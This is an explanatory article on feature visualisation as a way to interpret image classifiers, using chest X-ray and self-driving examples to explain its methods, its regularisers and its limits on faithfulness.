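# Feature visualisation as an explanation of image models in medicine and autonomous driving: uses and limits

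## What feature visualisation explains about an image model

Feature visualisation is a technique for explaining a trained image model, usually a neural network, by generating a picture that strongly activates one part of it. That part may be a single neuron or the output for a diagnosis such as "pneumonia". A computer typically starts with random noise and changes the picture in small steps, each chosen to increase that part's activation, until a pattern emerges that people can try to name. Researchers developed the technique on networks that sort photographs into everyday categories. Others have applied it to models for medical scans, tissue slides and self-driving cars, where a wrong answer can injure someone and the people responsible want to know what a model has learned before they rely on it.

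### From pixels to a prediction

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. An image network performs a long series of calculations on this grid and produces a score for each thing it can recognise. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical medical example, a network that takes a frontal chest X-ray, reduced to 224 by 224 pixels, and returns a probability that the patient has pneumonia.

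The network does its calculations in layers, and CheXNet has 121 of them. In a convolutional layer, the most common kind in such networks, the computer slides a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across the image. The numbers in the filter are *weights*. At each position, the computer multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. A high total means that this patch of the image resembles the filter. The total, usually with negative values set to zero, is an *activation*, and a *neuron* is the calculation that produces one activation at one position. All the activations from one filter, laid out as a grid, form a *channel*. The next layer applies its own filters to those channels, so it can match combinations of simpler patterns. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) gives the usual account for networks trained on photographs, in which the first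 layers detect edges and corners, the middle layers detect shapes such as a door or a leaf, and the layers near the end detect whole buildings or trees.

An algorithm sets a network's weights during training. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained their network on 98,637 X-rays, with labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. After each small batch of images, the algorithm adjusted the weights slightly to bring the outputs closer to the labels. This procedure keeps any pattern that helps to predict the label, whether or not a doctor would accept it as a sign of disease.

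CheXNet's final layer outputs one number, the *logit*, which can take any value. A fixed formula, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts the logit z into a probability p, so that a logit of 0 becomes 50%, a logit of 2 becomes 88% and a logit of −2 becomes 12%. A second version of the network covers fourteen diseases and has a separate logit for each, since a patient may have several at once. Photograph classifiers usually assign one class out of many, and their formula makes each probability depend on the logits of all the classes, so the probability of "banana" can rise because the logit for "lemon" has dropped. People who want to explain a class therefore tend to work with its logit rather than its probability.

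A *unit* is any part of the network that somebody wants to explain. It can be a neuron, a channel, the logit of a class, or a direction, which is a fixed mixture of many neurons in one layer. Directions are included because single neurons are not necessarily the right pieces to divide a network into. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) reached this conclusion in *Feature Visualization* after finding a neuron, in a network trained on photographs, that responded to two types of animal face and also to car bodies.

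### Four explanations of one chest X-ray classifier

If CheXNet returns a high probability of pneumonia for one patient, a radiologist could ask for any of four explanations.

| Explanation | Starting point | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | This patient's X-ray | Which pixels mattered in this image? | A heat map laid over the X-ray |
| Counterfactual image | This patient's X-ray | What change would flip the answer? | An altered version of the same X-ray |
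| Dataset example | A collection of real X-rays | Which existing images activate this unit most? | Real X-rays, usually of other patients |
| Feature visualisation | Noise, plus the network's weights | What does this unit respond to in general? | A synthetic picture |

Rajpurkar and colleagues supplied an attribution map with their network. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of channels, each a coarse grid over the chest. The program multiplies each channel by the weight that connects it to the pneumonia output, adds the results and enlarges the sum to the size of the X-ray. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, had earlier proposed a map that shows how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Both kinds of map show little more than where the influential pixels are. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine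 Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that they leave out what the network does with the region, and gives the example of a photograph whose heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. On a chest X-ray, a highlighted area over the lower left lung fits pneumonia, but it would also fit an old scar or a tube in the same place.

A counterfactual image shows what change to an image would alter a classifier's prediction, as well as where that change occurs. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, made such images for three chest X-ray classifiers with the same 121-layer design as CheXNet. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an X-ray into a short code and rebuilds the X-ray from it. To explain a prediction, they shifted the code in a direction that raises or lowers the classifier's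 output, rebuilt the image after each shift and combined the results into a short clip. In one clip, the patient's heart shrinks as the predicted probability of an enlarged heart falls and swells as it rises. Of two classifiers that both detected enlarged hearts, one seemed to depend mostly on one side of the heart and the other on both sides. The method is limited by the autoencoder, because a clip can only show the features a classifier uses if the code can represent them.

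Attribution maps and counterfactuals each concern one patient. To find dataset examples, researchers run the classifier over a large collection, such as the 112,120 X-rays from which CheXNet's training images came, and pick out the images with the highest pneumonia logit. These are real images and show the variety of cases that a unit responds to, but they also have much in common besides pneumonia. If the top twenty X-rays all show cloudy lungs, and most also show a breathing tube and the markings of one particular ward, the search alone doesn't show which of these raised the score.

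Feature visualisation uses a synthetic image instead of a patient's scan or a collection of existing images. The computer holds the model's weights fixed and changes the image's pixels to push the pneumonia logit as high as it can. Olah and colleagues argue that this helps to separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies those causes, because the optimisation has no need to add anything that doesn't raise the activation. A visualisation of cloudy lung tissue would be encouraging evidence about the classifier, but a radiologist could not learn from it whether cloudy tissue or something else produced a particular patient's high score.

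### Two meanings of "black box"

People often recommend feature visualisation as a way to open a black box, but the term has two meanings, and the difference matters in practice. Rudin distinguishes a function too complicated for any human to comprehend from one that is proprietary, which is a problem of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines access more exactly. An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs, whereas one with white-box access can also examine the weights, activations and gradients.

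A model can be a black box because its workings are secret or because people don't understand them, and either can be true without the other. Anyone can download the classifiers that Cohen and colleagues studied, including the weights, and still not know what a given neuron in the ninetieth layer does. A three-line checklist is easy to understand, but a company could keep it secret on its own server.

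Feature visualisation is a way to understand a model, but its standard form requires access to the model's weights. A program works backwards through them to compute the gradient, which lists, for each pixel, how much the chosen activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. A hospital that sends X-rays to a supplier's server and receives only a score, such as 91% for pneumonia, cannot do this. It could still alter an image at random, query the server again, keep any change that raised the score and repeat. He and Pugeault (2018), in *Deep saliency*, mention earlier work that used an evolutionary algorithm, which is a search of this kind, alongside gradients. But such a search needs many queries, and it can only target the outputs the supplier chooses to return, not units inside the network. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise that would work better, in which the supplier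 lets an auditor run any procedure on the model, including computing gradients, without letting the auditor copy it.

### Faithfulness, readability and trust

An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it reflects what the model does with real inputs, and *readable* to the degree that people can tell from it what a unit responds to. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured readability in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* by showing volunteers synthetic pictures for a channel and asking which of two real photographs would activate it more. Much of the literature speaks of *plausibility* instead, a word that the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses for an explanation's persuasiveness and understandability together. The distinction between those two matters for feature visualisation,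 because a picture can be easy to understand without being persuasive. If a picture for "pneumonia" plainly showed a printed letter, it would make no medical sense, and that would be useful because it could alert researchers that the model responds to the letter.

An explanation can also have only one of faithfulness and readability, as an invented case shows. A hospital trains a pneumonia classifier on its own X-rays. Its sickest patients cannot walk to the X-ray room, so staff X-ray them in bed with a mobile machine that prints "PORTABLE" in the corner of the image. After training, the classifier's logit for pneumonia starts at −2 and rises by up to 1 for the haze found in real lungs and by 4 for the printed word. Hazy lungs without the word therefore score at most −1, a probability of 27%, while clear lungs with the word score 2, a probability of 88%.

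An engineer now makes a feature visualisation of the pneumonia logit. To reduce noise in the picture, the engineer adds a regulariser, a constraint that here penalises fine, sharp detail. The regulariser also suppresses the small print, and Olah and colleagues warn that penalties of this type discourage genuine edges too. Haze survives because it is smooth, and the logit still rises because a synthetic picture can hold far more haze than any real lung. Every radiologist who looks at the result recognises pneumonia. The picture correctly shows that haze raises the logit, but it is badly wrong as an account of how the classifier sorts actual patients.

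The printed word in this example is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the model's makers want it to detect. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. Shortcuts are also common in real models. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes an experiment with laterality markers, the letters on an X-ray that show which side of the body is which. When the researchers pasted in a marker of the style more common among COVID-19 cases, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

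A panel of radiologists could not have found the fault in the visualisation by inspecting it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue more generally that when people judge an explanation's quality, they measure how convincing it is. Anyone who could judge its faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that no explanation can be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify, so we should ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose. Only tests on the network can settle that question. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) ran such tests on feature visualisations in *Don't trust your eyes*, and the results left them doubtful about the method.

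*Trust*, by contrast, is an attitude of the user. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a person trusts a model when they believe it can keep to a stated contract, such as "detects pneumonia in this hospital's patients", and accept the risk of harm if it does not. The trust is *warranted* only if the model's real ability to keep the contract causes it. The paper suggests testing this by making the model better or worse and checking whether the trust changes. Trust based on the invented classifier's visualisation fails this test. If the engineers retrained the network on images with the corners cropped, so that it had to rely on the lungs, the model would be much better but the visualisation would look much the same. Any confidence the radiologists drew from the picture therefore had nothing to do with whether the classifier worked.

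Real explanations have a milder form of this problem. Cohen and colleagues showed two radiologists 240 predictions, half of them false alarms, once with attribution maps and once with their own counterfactual clips. The clips raised the radiologists' confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. They did not lower confidence in the false alarms, as one would want an explanation to do, and the researchers were concerned about overconfidence.

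### Origins, and the demand from medicine and driving

The core idea dates from 2009, when Erhan, Bengio and colleagues named it *activation maximisation* in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They worked with handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural scenes of 12 by 12, and were surprised to find that most random starting images led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit. Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and published class visualisations alongside saliency maps. *Inceptionism*, the 2015 Google post behind the "DeepDream" images, made the technique widely known, partly as art. It also included an early use of the technique for diagnosis. When Mordvintsev and colleagues synthesised pictures of dumbbells, the pictures included muscular arms, perhaps because the training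 photographs had never shown a dumbbell without an arm. Two years later, Olah and colleagues published visualisations of every channel in GoogLeNet, a well-known photograph network, and a method for making cleaner images that many later studies adopted. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) announced Lucid, a free software library for feature visualisation.

The dumbbells suggest why people in medicine became interested in feature visualisation. Much of the demand for explanations in medicine concerns single decisions. A doctor wants to know why a model flagged a particular patient's X-ray, and Casper and colleagues note that people in the European Union who are harmed by automated decisions may have a right to an explanation. But someone who examines decisions one at a time will find an unexpected shortcut only if they come across an image that contains it and recognise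 it there. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, call this the main limitation of explanations tied to one input, and cite coloured plasters in skin-cancer images among the cues that networks have picked up. The problem is particularly hard for a hospital about to buy a classifier, because the images on which the classifier will fail may not exist yet. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, investigated this risk by testing pneumonia networks across three hospital systems with 158,323 X-rays. Feature visualisation raised the possibility of finding such faults in the network itself before any patient was involved, although it covers one unit at a time and a full picture of a model would need a great many visualisations.

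The case for general explanations is, if anything, stronger in driving than in medicine, because a radiologist can study a heat map before signing a report, but a heat map of a braking decision is useful only afterwards. Test drives also contain few of the rare scenes that matter most. Bykov and colleagues found that the "Siberian husky" logit of a standard photograph network also gave high scores to images with snowy backgrounds. A pedestrian detector could similarly learn to rely on the stripes of a crossing, and its engineers would want to discover this by examining the network before the car encountered someone crossing where there were no stripes.

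## How a feature visualisation is made

The goal of feature visualisation fits into a single formula, which Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write like this:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here x is an image, written as a list of pixel values, and a(x) is the unit's activation for that image. The regulariser R(x) is a number that grows as the image becomes less natural by some chosen measure, and λ (lambda) sets its weight. "Argmax" means the image for which the expression in brackets is largest, so x* is the finished picture. The engineer chooses a, R and λ, and each choice can change what the picture shows.

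### Choosing the unit

For a diagnosis or a type of object, the obvious unit to visualise is the output for that class, and the engineer can maximise either its logit or its probability. A classifier that assigns one class out of many computes each class's probability by raising e to the power of its logit and dividing by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. If only "banana" and "lemon" matter and both have a logit of 2, each gets 50%. Changing the image so that the lemon logit falls to −2 raises the probability of "banana" to 98%, even if the banana logit stays the same. Maximising the probability may therefore remove lemon features from the picture as much as it adds banana features.

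Fel and colleagues maximise logits. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) maximises the logarithm of the probability, which the program can still raise by suppressing rival classes. That is sensible for finding out what distinguishes bananas from the classifier's other classes, but readers of the picture need to be told that this objective was used. A pneumonia classifier with a single output has no rival classes, so the logit and the probability rise and fall together. The logit is still easier to maximise, because the probability flattens out at both ends. Between logits of 6 and 7, the probability rises by only 0.16 percentage points, so the program has almost no slope to follow.

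The engineer can choose to visualise a neuron, a channel or a direction inside the network. A neuron responds to one patch of the image, so its visualisation shows a pattern in one place. A channel's activation is usually averaged over all positions, and the program can raise that average by repeating the pattern everywhere. Channel visualisations therefore often look like wallpaper, but the repetition comes from the objective and is not evidence that real images contain the pattern many times. For a direction, the program maximises a weighted sum of neuron activations. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) describes a simple version, in which the researchers find the neurons that contributed to a particular prediction and maximise the sum of their activations. Activation atlases, which pathologists have used on tissue slides, also rely on directions.

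### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

People turned to directions largely because some neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron in GoogLeNet, for example, responds to both animal faces and car bodies. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. A visualisation of one may show only a cat, only a car or a confusing blend, depending on the starting image.

A direction can separate concepts that a single neuron mixes. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 4 for both a cat's face and the front of a car, while neuron B has an activation of 3 for the cat and 0 for the car. The direction "A minus four thirds of B" gives 0 for the cat and 4 for the car, so it responds only to the car, which neither neuron does alone. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, networks contain many such mixtures because they represent more concepts than they have neurons, so unrelated concepts share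 neurons.

A layer can have hundreds of neurons, too many for anyone to guess the right mixtures by hand. One way to find them is to train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, on the activations of the first. It rebuilds each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. These directions, called features, can then serve as units. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. The autoencoders split some of the mixed neurons into cleaner features and revealed curve detectors that earlier researchers, looking at one neuron at a time, had not found. *SALVE* (2025) describes how to run activation maximisation on such a feature, which works the same way as for a neuron. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) do not use a sparse autoencoder. They trace which earlier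 parts of the network feed into a mixed neuron for different inputs, and use this to divide it into several "virtual" neurons.

A sparse autoencoder only approximates the network, so a picture of one of its features explains the original model only indirectly. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this extra step is mostly unnecessary. He had helped to make the cat-and-car neuron famous and now thinks that he and his colleagues misread it. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* summarises the new reading, in which a cat's face and a car seen at an angle share a V shape. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. A revision to the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V in common.

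Cammarata retrained the image model InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Cammarata's evidence also includes a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, which suggested that about 90% of neurons have one main job if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately.

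The other recent evidence for single neurons comes only from language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. But they measured what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas a feature visualisation shows what makes a neuron activate. One of their neurons adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs have little in common even though its output is consistent, so a feature visualisation of such a neuron could still be a jumble.

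*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations built from neurons need no more parts than those built from sparse autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studied one language model and concluded that most of its neurons have a single dominant role, though some are genuinely polysemantic. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), extended one of that paper's tests to 23 language models. For each word or word fragment, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, which rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 within one family. An explanation might therefore have to mention a great many neurons, even if every one were readable.

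IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. The V shape is a good test of that complaint. If plain V shapes, with no cat or car in the image, activated the neuron about as strongly as cats and cars do, "V shape" would be a satisfying explanation. If they activated it only weakly, "V shape" would describe what the examples share but not what the neuron detects.

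The dispute remains open for medicine and driving because none of this work examined a medical or driving model. Cammarata's result covers one family of photograph classifiers, and the readable version was a redesigned one. A hospital's classifier may have an older design, or it may be a *vision transformer*, a newer type of network that cuts the image into patches and uses information from all of them when processing each one. An engineer who wants to explain an inner unit of such a model should check that unit against real images before naming it. Choosing the class logit avoids the argument about neurons, but a logit can also respond to several unrelated things, as the invented pneumonia classifier did to haze and to the word "PORTABLE".

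### The starting image and the climb

Once the unit is chosen, the program starts from an image that is usually random noise, as in *SALVE*, or flat grey with a little noise added. A real photograph is a poor starting image for an explanation, because any part the program leaves unchanged looks like something the unit responds to.

The program cannot try every image. A greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 levels of brightness has so many possible versions that their number runs to more than 120,000 digits. Instead the program repeats one rule:

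new x = clip(x + η × gradient of [a(x) − λR(x)])

The gradient is that of the whole expression in brackets, including the penalty. The step size η (eta) is small, so each step changes the image slightly in the direction that improves the expression fastest. "Clip" then sets any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest limit of that range.

An image of two neighbouring pixels shows how much a feature visualisation depends on the regulariser. Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of the left and right pixels, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The unit's activation is a = 3x₁ − x₂, which is highest when the left pixel is white and the right one is black. The regulariser is the penalty λ(x₁ − x₂)², which grows with the difference in brightness.

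With no penalty, the program makes x₁ as large and x₂ as small as it can, which gives (1, 0). With λ = 1, the slope for the left pixel is 3 − 2(x₁ − x₂). The difference x₁ − x₂ cannot exceed 1, so this slope is always at least 1 and the left pixel still goes to white. The slope for the right pixel is −1 + 2(x₁ − x₂), which reaches zero at x₂ = 0.5 when x₁ = 1. With λ = 2, the right pixel's slope becomes −1 + 4(x₁ − x₂), which reaches zero at x₂ = 0.75 when x₁ = 1. The left pixel's slope there is 2, so it stays white.

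| λ | Best picture (x₁, x₂) | Difference between the pixels | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0.75) | 0.25 | 2.25 |

The update rule reaches these answers without algebra. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the program starts from grey, (0.5, 0.5), and moves to (0.8, 0.4), then (1, 0.38), then (1, 0.404). The right pixel then rises slowly towards 0.5.

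Changing λ changed the picture, although the unit stayed the same. Someone shown only the first picture would say that the unit detects an edge, and someone shown only the last would say that it detects brightness. Both would be partly right, since the sharp edge gives an activation of 3 and two white pixels give 2. But neither could work that out from one picture, and neither would know that their description depended on an engineer's choice of λ.

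### Why plain ascent gives noise

The program could have done without a penalty for two pixels, but it usually needs one for 50,176. Suppose that brightening a pixel slightly raises the pneumonia logit for half of the pixels and slightly lowers it for the other half, that the two kinds are scattered at random, and that taking one pixel from black to white changes the logit by 0.01. The program can shift every pixel by 1% of the brightness range in whichever direction raises the logit. Each shift adds 0.0001, and together they add about 5, enough to raise the predicted probability of pneumonia from 12% to 95%. The change looks like faint static, if it is visible at all. A smooth patch of haze barely changes the logit, because the gains and losses within the patch cancel out.

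Real networks are not this simple, but over small changes they behave similarly enough that static raises an activation very efficiently. Fel and colleagues connect the noise with *adversarial examples*, images altered almost invisibly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Networks trained to withstand such alterations produce less noise under activation maximisation. Layers that shrink the image by skipping or merging positions leave a fine grid in the gradient, and Olah and colleagues suspected that this was another cause of the noise.

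The network really does respond to the noise, so the noise is not a fault in the program. Someone worried about deliberate attacks would want to know this. But the noise is useless for describing how the unit responds to X-rays or road scenes, because none of them look like it.

### Penalties, transformations and waves

The most direct remedy is to include a measure of roughness in R. *Total variation* adds up the differences between all neighbouring pixels, so the two-pixel penalty above is a small version of it. Static has a high total variation because almost every pixel differs from its neighbours. *SALVE* combines total variation with a penalty on the sum of the squared pixel values, which discourages extreme brightness. Penalising total variation also discourages genuine edges, so some researchers have replaced the penalty with a filter that blurs flat regions and preserves strong edges.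 Others smooth the gradient instead of the image, so that fine detail builds up only if successive steps keep adding it.

A different remedy is to change the image slightly before each step. The program shifts it by a few pixels, which is called jitter, or rotates, rescales or crops it, and aims for a high average activation over all these versions. If a fine checkerboard happens to line up with a unit's weights, shifting it by one pixel puts every white square where a black one was, which cancels the activation it gained in the old position. A shape twenty pixels wide still overlaps with most of itself after the same shift, so its average activation stays high.

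Fel and colleagues say it is common knowledge that deeper networks need more of these transformations and stronger ones. Each transformation also hides whatever it averages out. For example, if the program mirrors the image at random, a visualisation of a chest X-ray unit cannot show that the unit responds only when the heart is on one particular side.

The program can also work with waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves that run across it in different directions. Long waves make up the broad areas of light and dark, while short ones carry fine detail. A mathematical procedure called the *Fourier transform* converts an image into a list of its waves and back again. Olah and colleagues let the program adjust the waves, boosted the long ones, and converted the result into pixels at every step. Unlike a penalty, this rules out no images and doesn't change which one is best. But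 the landscape has many peaks and the program stops after a few hundred steps, so where it ends up depends on its early steps, which now produce broad shapes.

This recipe, with about a dozen transformations, worked well on the networks of its day but not on later ones. Fel and colleagues made ten visualisations for each of 1,000 classes in a vision transformer and averaged the strengths of the waves. The pictures had far more energy in the fast waves than real photographs do, a problem the researchers had not seen in older networks. They think that the boost for slow waves is too weak for very deep networks, and that fast waves eventually get through no matter how many transformations one adds.

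### Learned generators and fixed magnitudes

Total variation and similar measures describe real images only crudely. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the Preferred Inputs for Neurons in Neural Networks via Deep Generator Networks*, used a description learned from images. They placed a generator, a network trained to turn a short code of numbers into a realistic picture, in front of the network they wanted to explain. The program then changes the code instead of the pixels, so every picture it produces looks roughly like the generator's training images.

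The results are far more realistic, but Fel and colleagues object that nobody can tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. A generator trained on chest X-rays would draw ribs in every picture, whether or not the pneumonia logit depended on them. If the generator had never learned to draw printed letters, the search could not reveal the invented classifier's response to "PORTABLE".

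Fel and colleagues therefore looked for the weakest assumption that would still give readable pictures. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is the position of its peaks. Experiments on human vision had shown that people recognise objects mainly by phase. Their method, *MACO*, fixes each magnitude at its average over a large set of real photographs and lets the program change only the phases, so the fast waves can no longer take over. The program also has half as many numbers to adjust, there is no λ to choose, and random crops and a little added noise are the only transformations needed.

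The program also records the gradient at every pixel. Pixels where the gradient stayed small throughout the run had little effect on the activation, so the program makes them transparent in the finished picture so that viewers know to ignore them.

The researchers evaluated MACO on three photograph classifiers, two of them vision transformers, with 500 class visualisations for each. They compared it with the Fourier method of Olah and colleagues and with an older method that works on pixels. They measured realism by comparing a network's internal responses to the pictures with its responses to real photographs of the same class. MACO did best on every comparison, but its lead over the Fourier method was small on one standard measure (231 against 250 on one of the transformers, where lower is better). They also gave the pictures to six other classifiers, which recognised the intended class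 in 48–97% of MACO's pictures and 20–64% of the Fourier pictures, depending on which network was visualised and which classified the pictures.

In one study, 174 people looked at two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and had to choose the copy that would activate the unit for a class more. Those who had first seen MACO visualisations for the class chose correctly more often than those who had seen Fourier visualisations. The Fourier group did not do significantly better than people who had seen no visualisation. All groups found the task harder with vision transformers.

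When the researchers removed parts of the method, they found a trade-off between how realistic a picture looked and how strongly it activated the unit. On one transformer, the full method produced pictures with an average logit of about 5. Without the crops and the noise, the logit rose to nearly 12, but the pictures became less realistic. Fel and colleagues also accept that a picture may have to depart from the wave magnitudes of natural images to reveal a spurious feature, in which case their constraint would make the feature harder to find. The constraint also depends on which images are used to compute the average magnitudes. Magnitudes computed from holiday photographs make little sense for a chest X-ray, and some researchers have designed image priors specifically for chest X-rays.

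### Matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real reference images instead of maximising the activation. For a class, the reference images are a random selection of its photographs. For an inner neuron, they are small crops that activate it strongly. The program runs these images through the network and records how the activations in each channel are distributed, meaning how many positions have a high value, how many a middling one and so on. It then changes the synthetic image until its activations are distributed in the same way.

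The program compares the synthetic image with the reference images by sorting each channel's values. Suppose a channel has the values 2, 9 and 4 at three positions in the synthetic image, and 1, 3 and 5 in the references. The program pairs lowest with lowest and highest with highest, so the targets for the three positions are 1, 5 and 3. The average squared difference, which the program tries to reduce, is (1 + 16 + 1) / 3 = 6. Because the values are sorted, the result depends on how many high values there are, not on where they occur in the image. A picture covered in dogs' eyes therefore scores badly unless the reference images are covered in them too.

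For inner neurons, matching activations can add irrelevant content to the picture. If most of the photographs that activate a beak detector also show grass, for example, the picture would include grass. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score, computed with an attribution method, that estimates how much it contributed to the neuron they want to explain. This removes grass that contributed nothing. Their method takes about 40 seconds for a class picture and two to three minutes for an inner neuron, while MACO needs less than half a minute.

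VITAL was tested on five photograph classifiers, including two vision transformers. One of the transformers assigned 99.8% of VITAL's pictures to the intended class, against 44% of MACO's and 25% of the Fourier method's. A separate model that matches images with captions named the right class for 68% of VITAL's pictures, 4% of MACO's and 65% of real photographs. DeepInversion, which also uses activation statistics, matched or slightly beat VITAL on some measures, but it does not work on transformers or inner neurons. VITAL did best on all three tasks in a study with 58 people, who rated how well pictures fitted a given word, rated how well pictures of inner neurons fitted crops of real photographs, and described pictures in their own words.

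Some of this success is built into the method. The program makes the picture resemble, as the network processes them, reference images chosen because they activate the neuron strongly, and participants in the second task then judged whether the picture resembled images of that kind. This resemblance can also mislead anyone who wants to find out what a classifier relies on. The standard version uses no relevance scores for classes, so if most of a hospital's pneumonia X-rays show a breathing tube and some channel responds to tubes, a tube can appear in the picture even if it has no effect on the pneumonia logit. A VITAL picture of a class is close to a summary of the class's images as the network processes them. The engineer also needs suitable real images, which someone auditing another organisation's model may not have.

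MACO's scores also differ widely between the two papers. In MACO's own evaluation, networks other than the one used to make the pictures recognised at least 48% of them, and usually many more. In VITAL's evaluation, recognition ranged from 9% to 66%, even though the networks tested were the ones whose logits MACO had maximised. The two papers used different classifiers, and Görgün and colleagues made MACO's pictures 224 pixels across, whereas Fel and colleagues made them 512. The published figures don't show how much each difference mattered, so neither set of scores can be treated as a fixed property of the method.

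### Diffusion models

More recent methods have returned to learned generators, usually a *diffusion model*, which produces pictures from written prompts by removing noise step by step. Carnemolla and colleagues use one to search through words. A language model fills the gaps in a sentence, the diffusion model Stable Diffusion draws a picture from the sentence, and the classifier processes the picture. The gradient runs back through all three models and adjusts which words fill the gaps. Another model then uses the successful pictures to write a report on what the classifier seems to respond to. The method does not require the classifier's training data.

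However, the method makes its pictures from a text prompt, so it can only find what words can express and Stable Diffusion can draw. In a study with 100 participants, people who compared its pictures with highlighted regions of real photographs tended to see similarities in subject or context. An earlier diffusion method with no readable prompt did better on shape, texture and colour. Weaker performance on texture would be a serious drawback in medicine, where the difference between two tissues may be a texture with no everyday name.

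Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, do without the prompt. They also change the question. Let p(x) be the probability of coming across image x among natural images and s(x) the activation of the unit. They define a new distribution:

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β s(x)) / Z

Here β (beta) sets how strongly activation counts, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 1% of photographs show zebras, and a stripe detector has an activation of 4 for those and 0 for all others. Zebras then make up 36% of the new distribution with β = 1 and 97% with β = 2. A diffusion model supplies p, and the program samples pictures from q by nudging the denoising towards higher activation.

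The most probable image under q maximises s(x) + (1/β) log p(x). This is the objective of ordinary activation maximisation, with λ = 1/β and a regulariser that measures how improbable x is as a photograph. Zhou and colleagues instead draw samples from q, which can differ greatly from the most probable image. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, but that sequence is too unlikely to see in practice, and a typical one has about sixty heads. Similarly, the most probable image can be odd even when the regulariser is good.

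They applied the method to sparse autoencoder-style features in DINOv3, a recent vision model. They also find a weakness in collecting the real images above some activation threshold. Many of those images may lie only just above it, so a slightly different threshold would replace them with others. The old objection to learned generators still holds. Görgün and colleagues see diffusion as a promising route to photorealism, but warn that it can introduce its own artefacts and make the picture less faithful to the network under study. A diffusion model that has seen few X-rays would be a particularly doubtful source of p for a radiology model.

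*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies activation maximisation to features inside diffusion models. For one chosen stage of the denoising, the method optimises the compressed code from which the model builds its picture, then decodes the result into an image people can inspect.

### Repeating the run and comparing with real images

A single run finds one peak, so the engineer should repeat it from different random starts. If ten runs produce versions of the same pattern, the result is at least stable. If six show something like fur and four show something like a wheel, the unit probably responds to both, and publishing only the clearest picture would mislead. Repetition can still miss a pattern, because a strong peak may attract every run. Olah and colleagues dealt with this by optimising several pictures together and adding a term that raises the objective when the pictures differ.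 This term can also produce meaningless differences.

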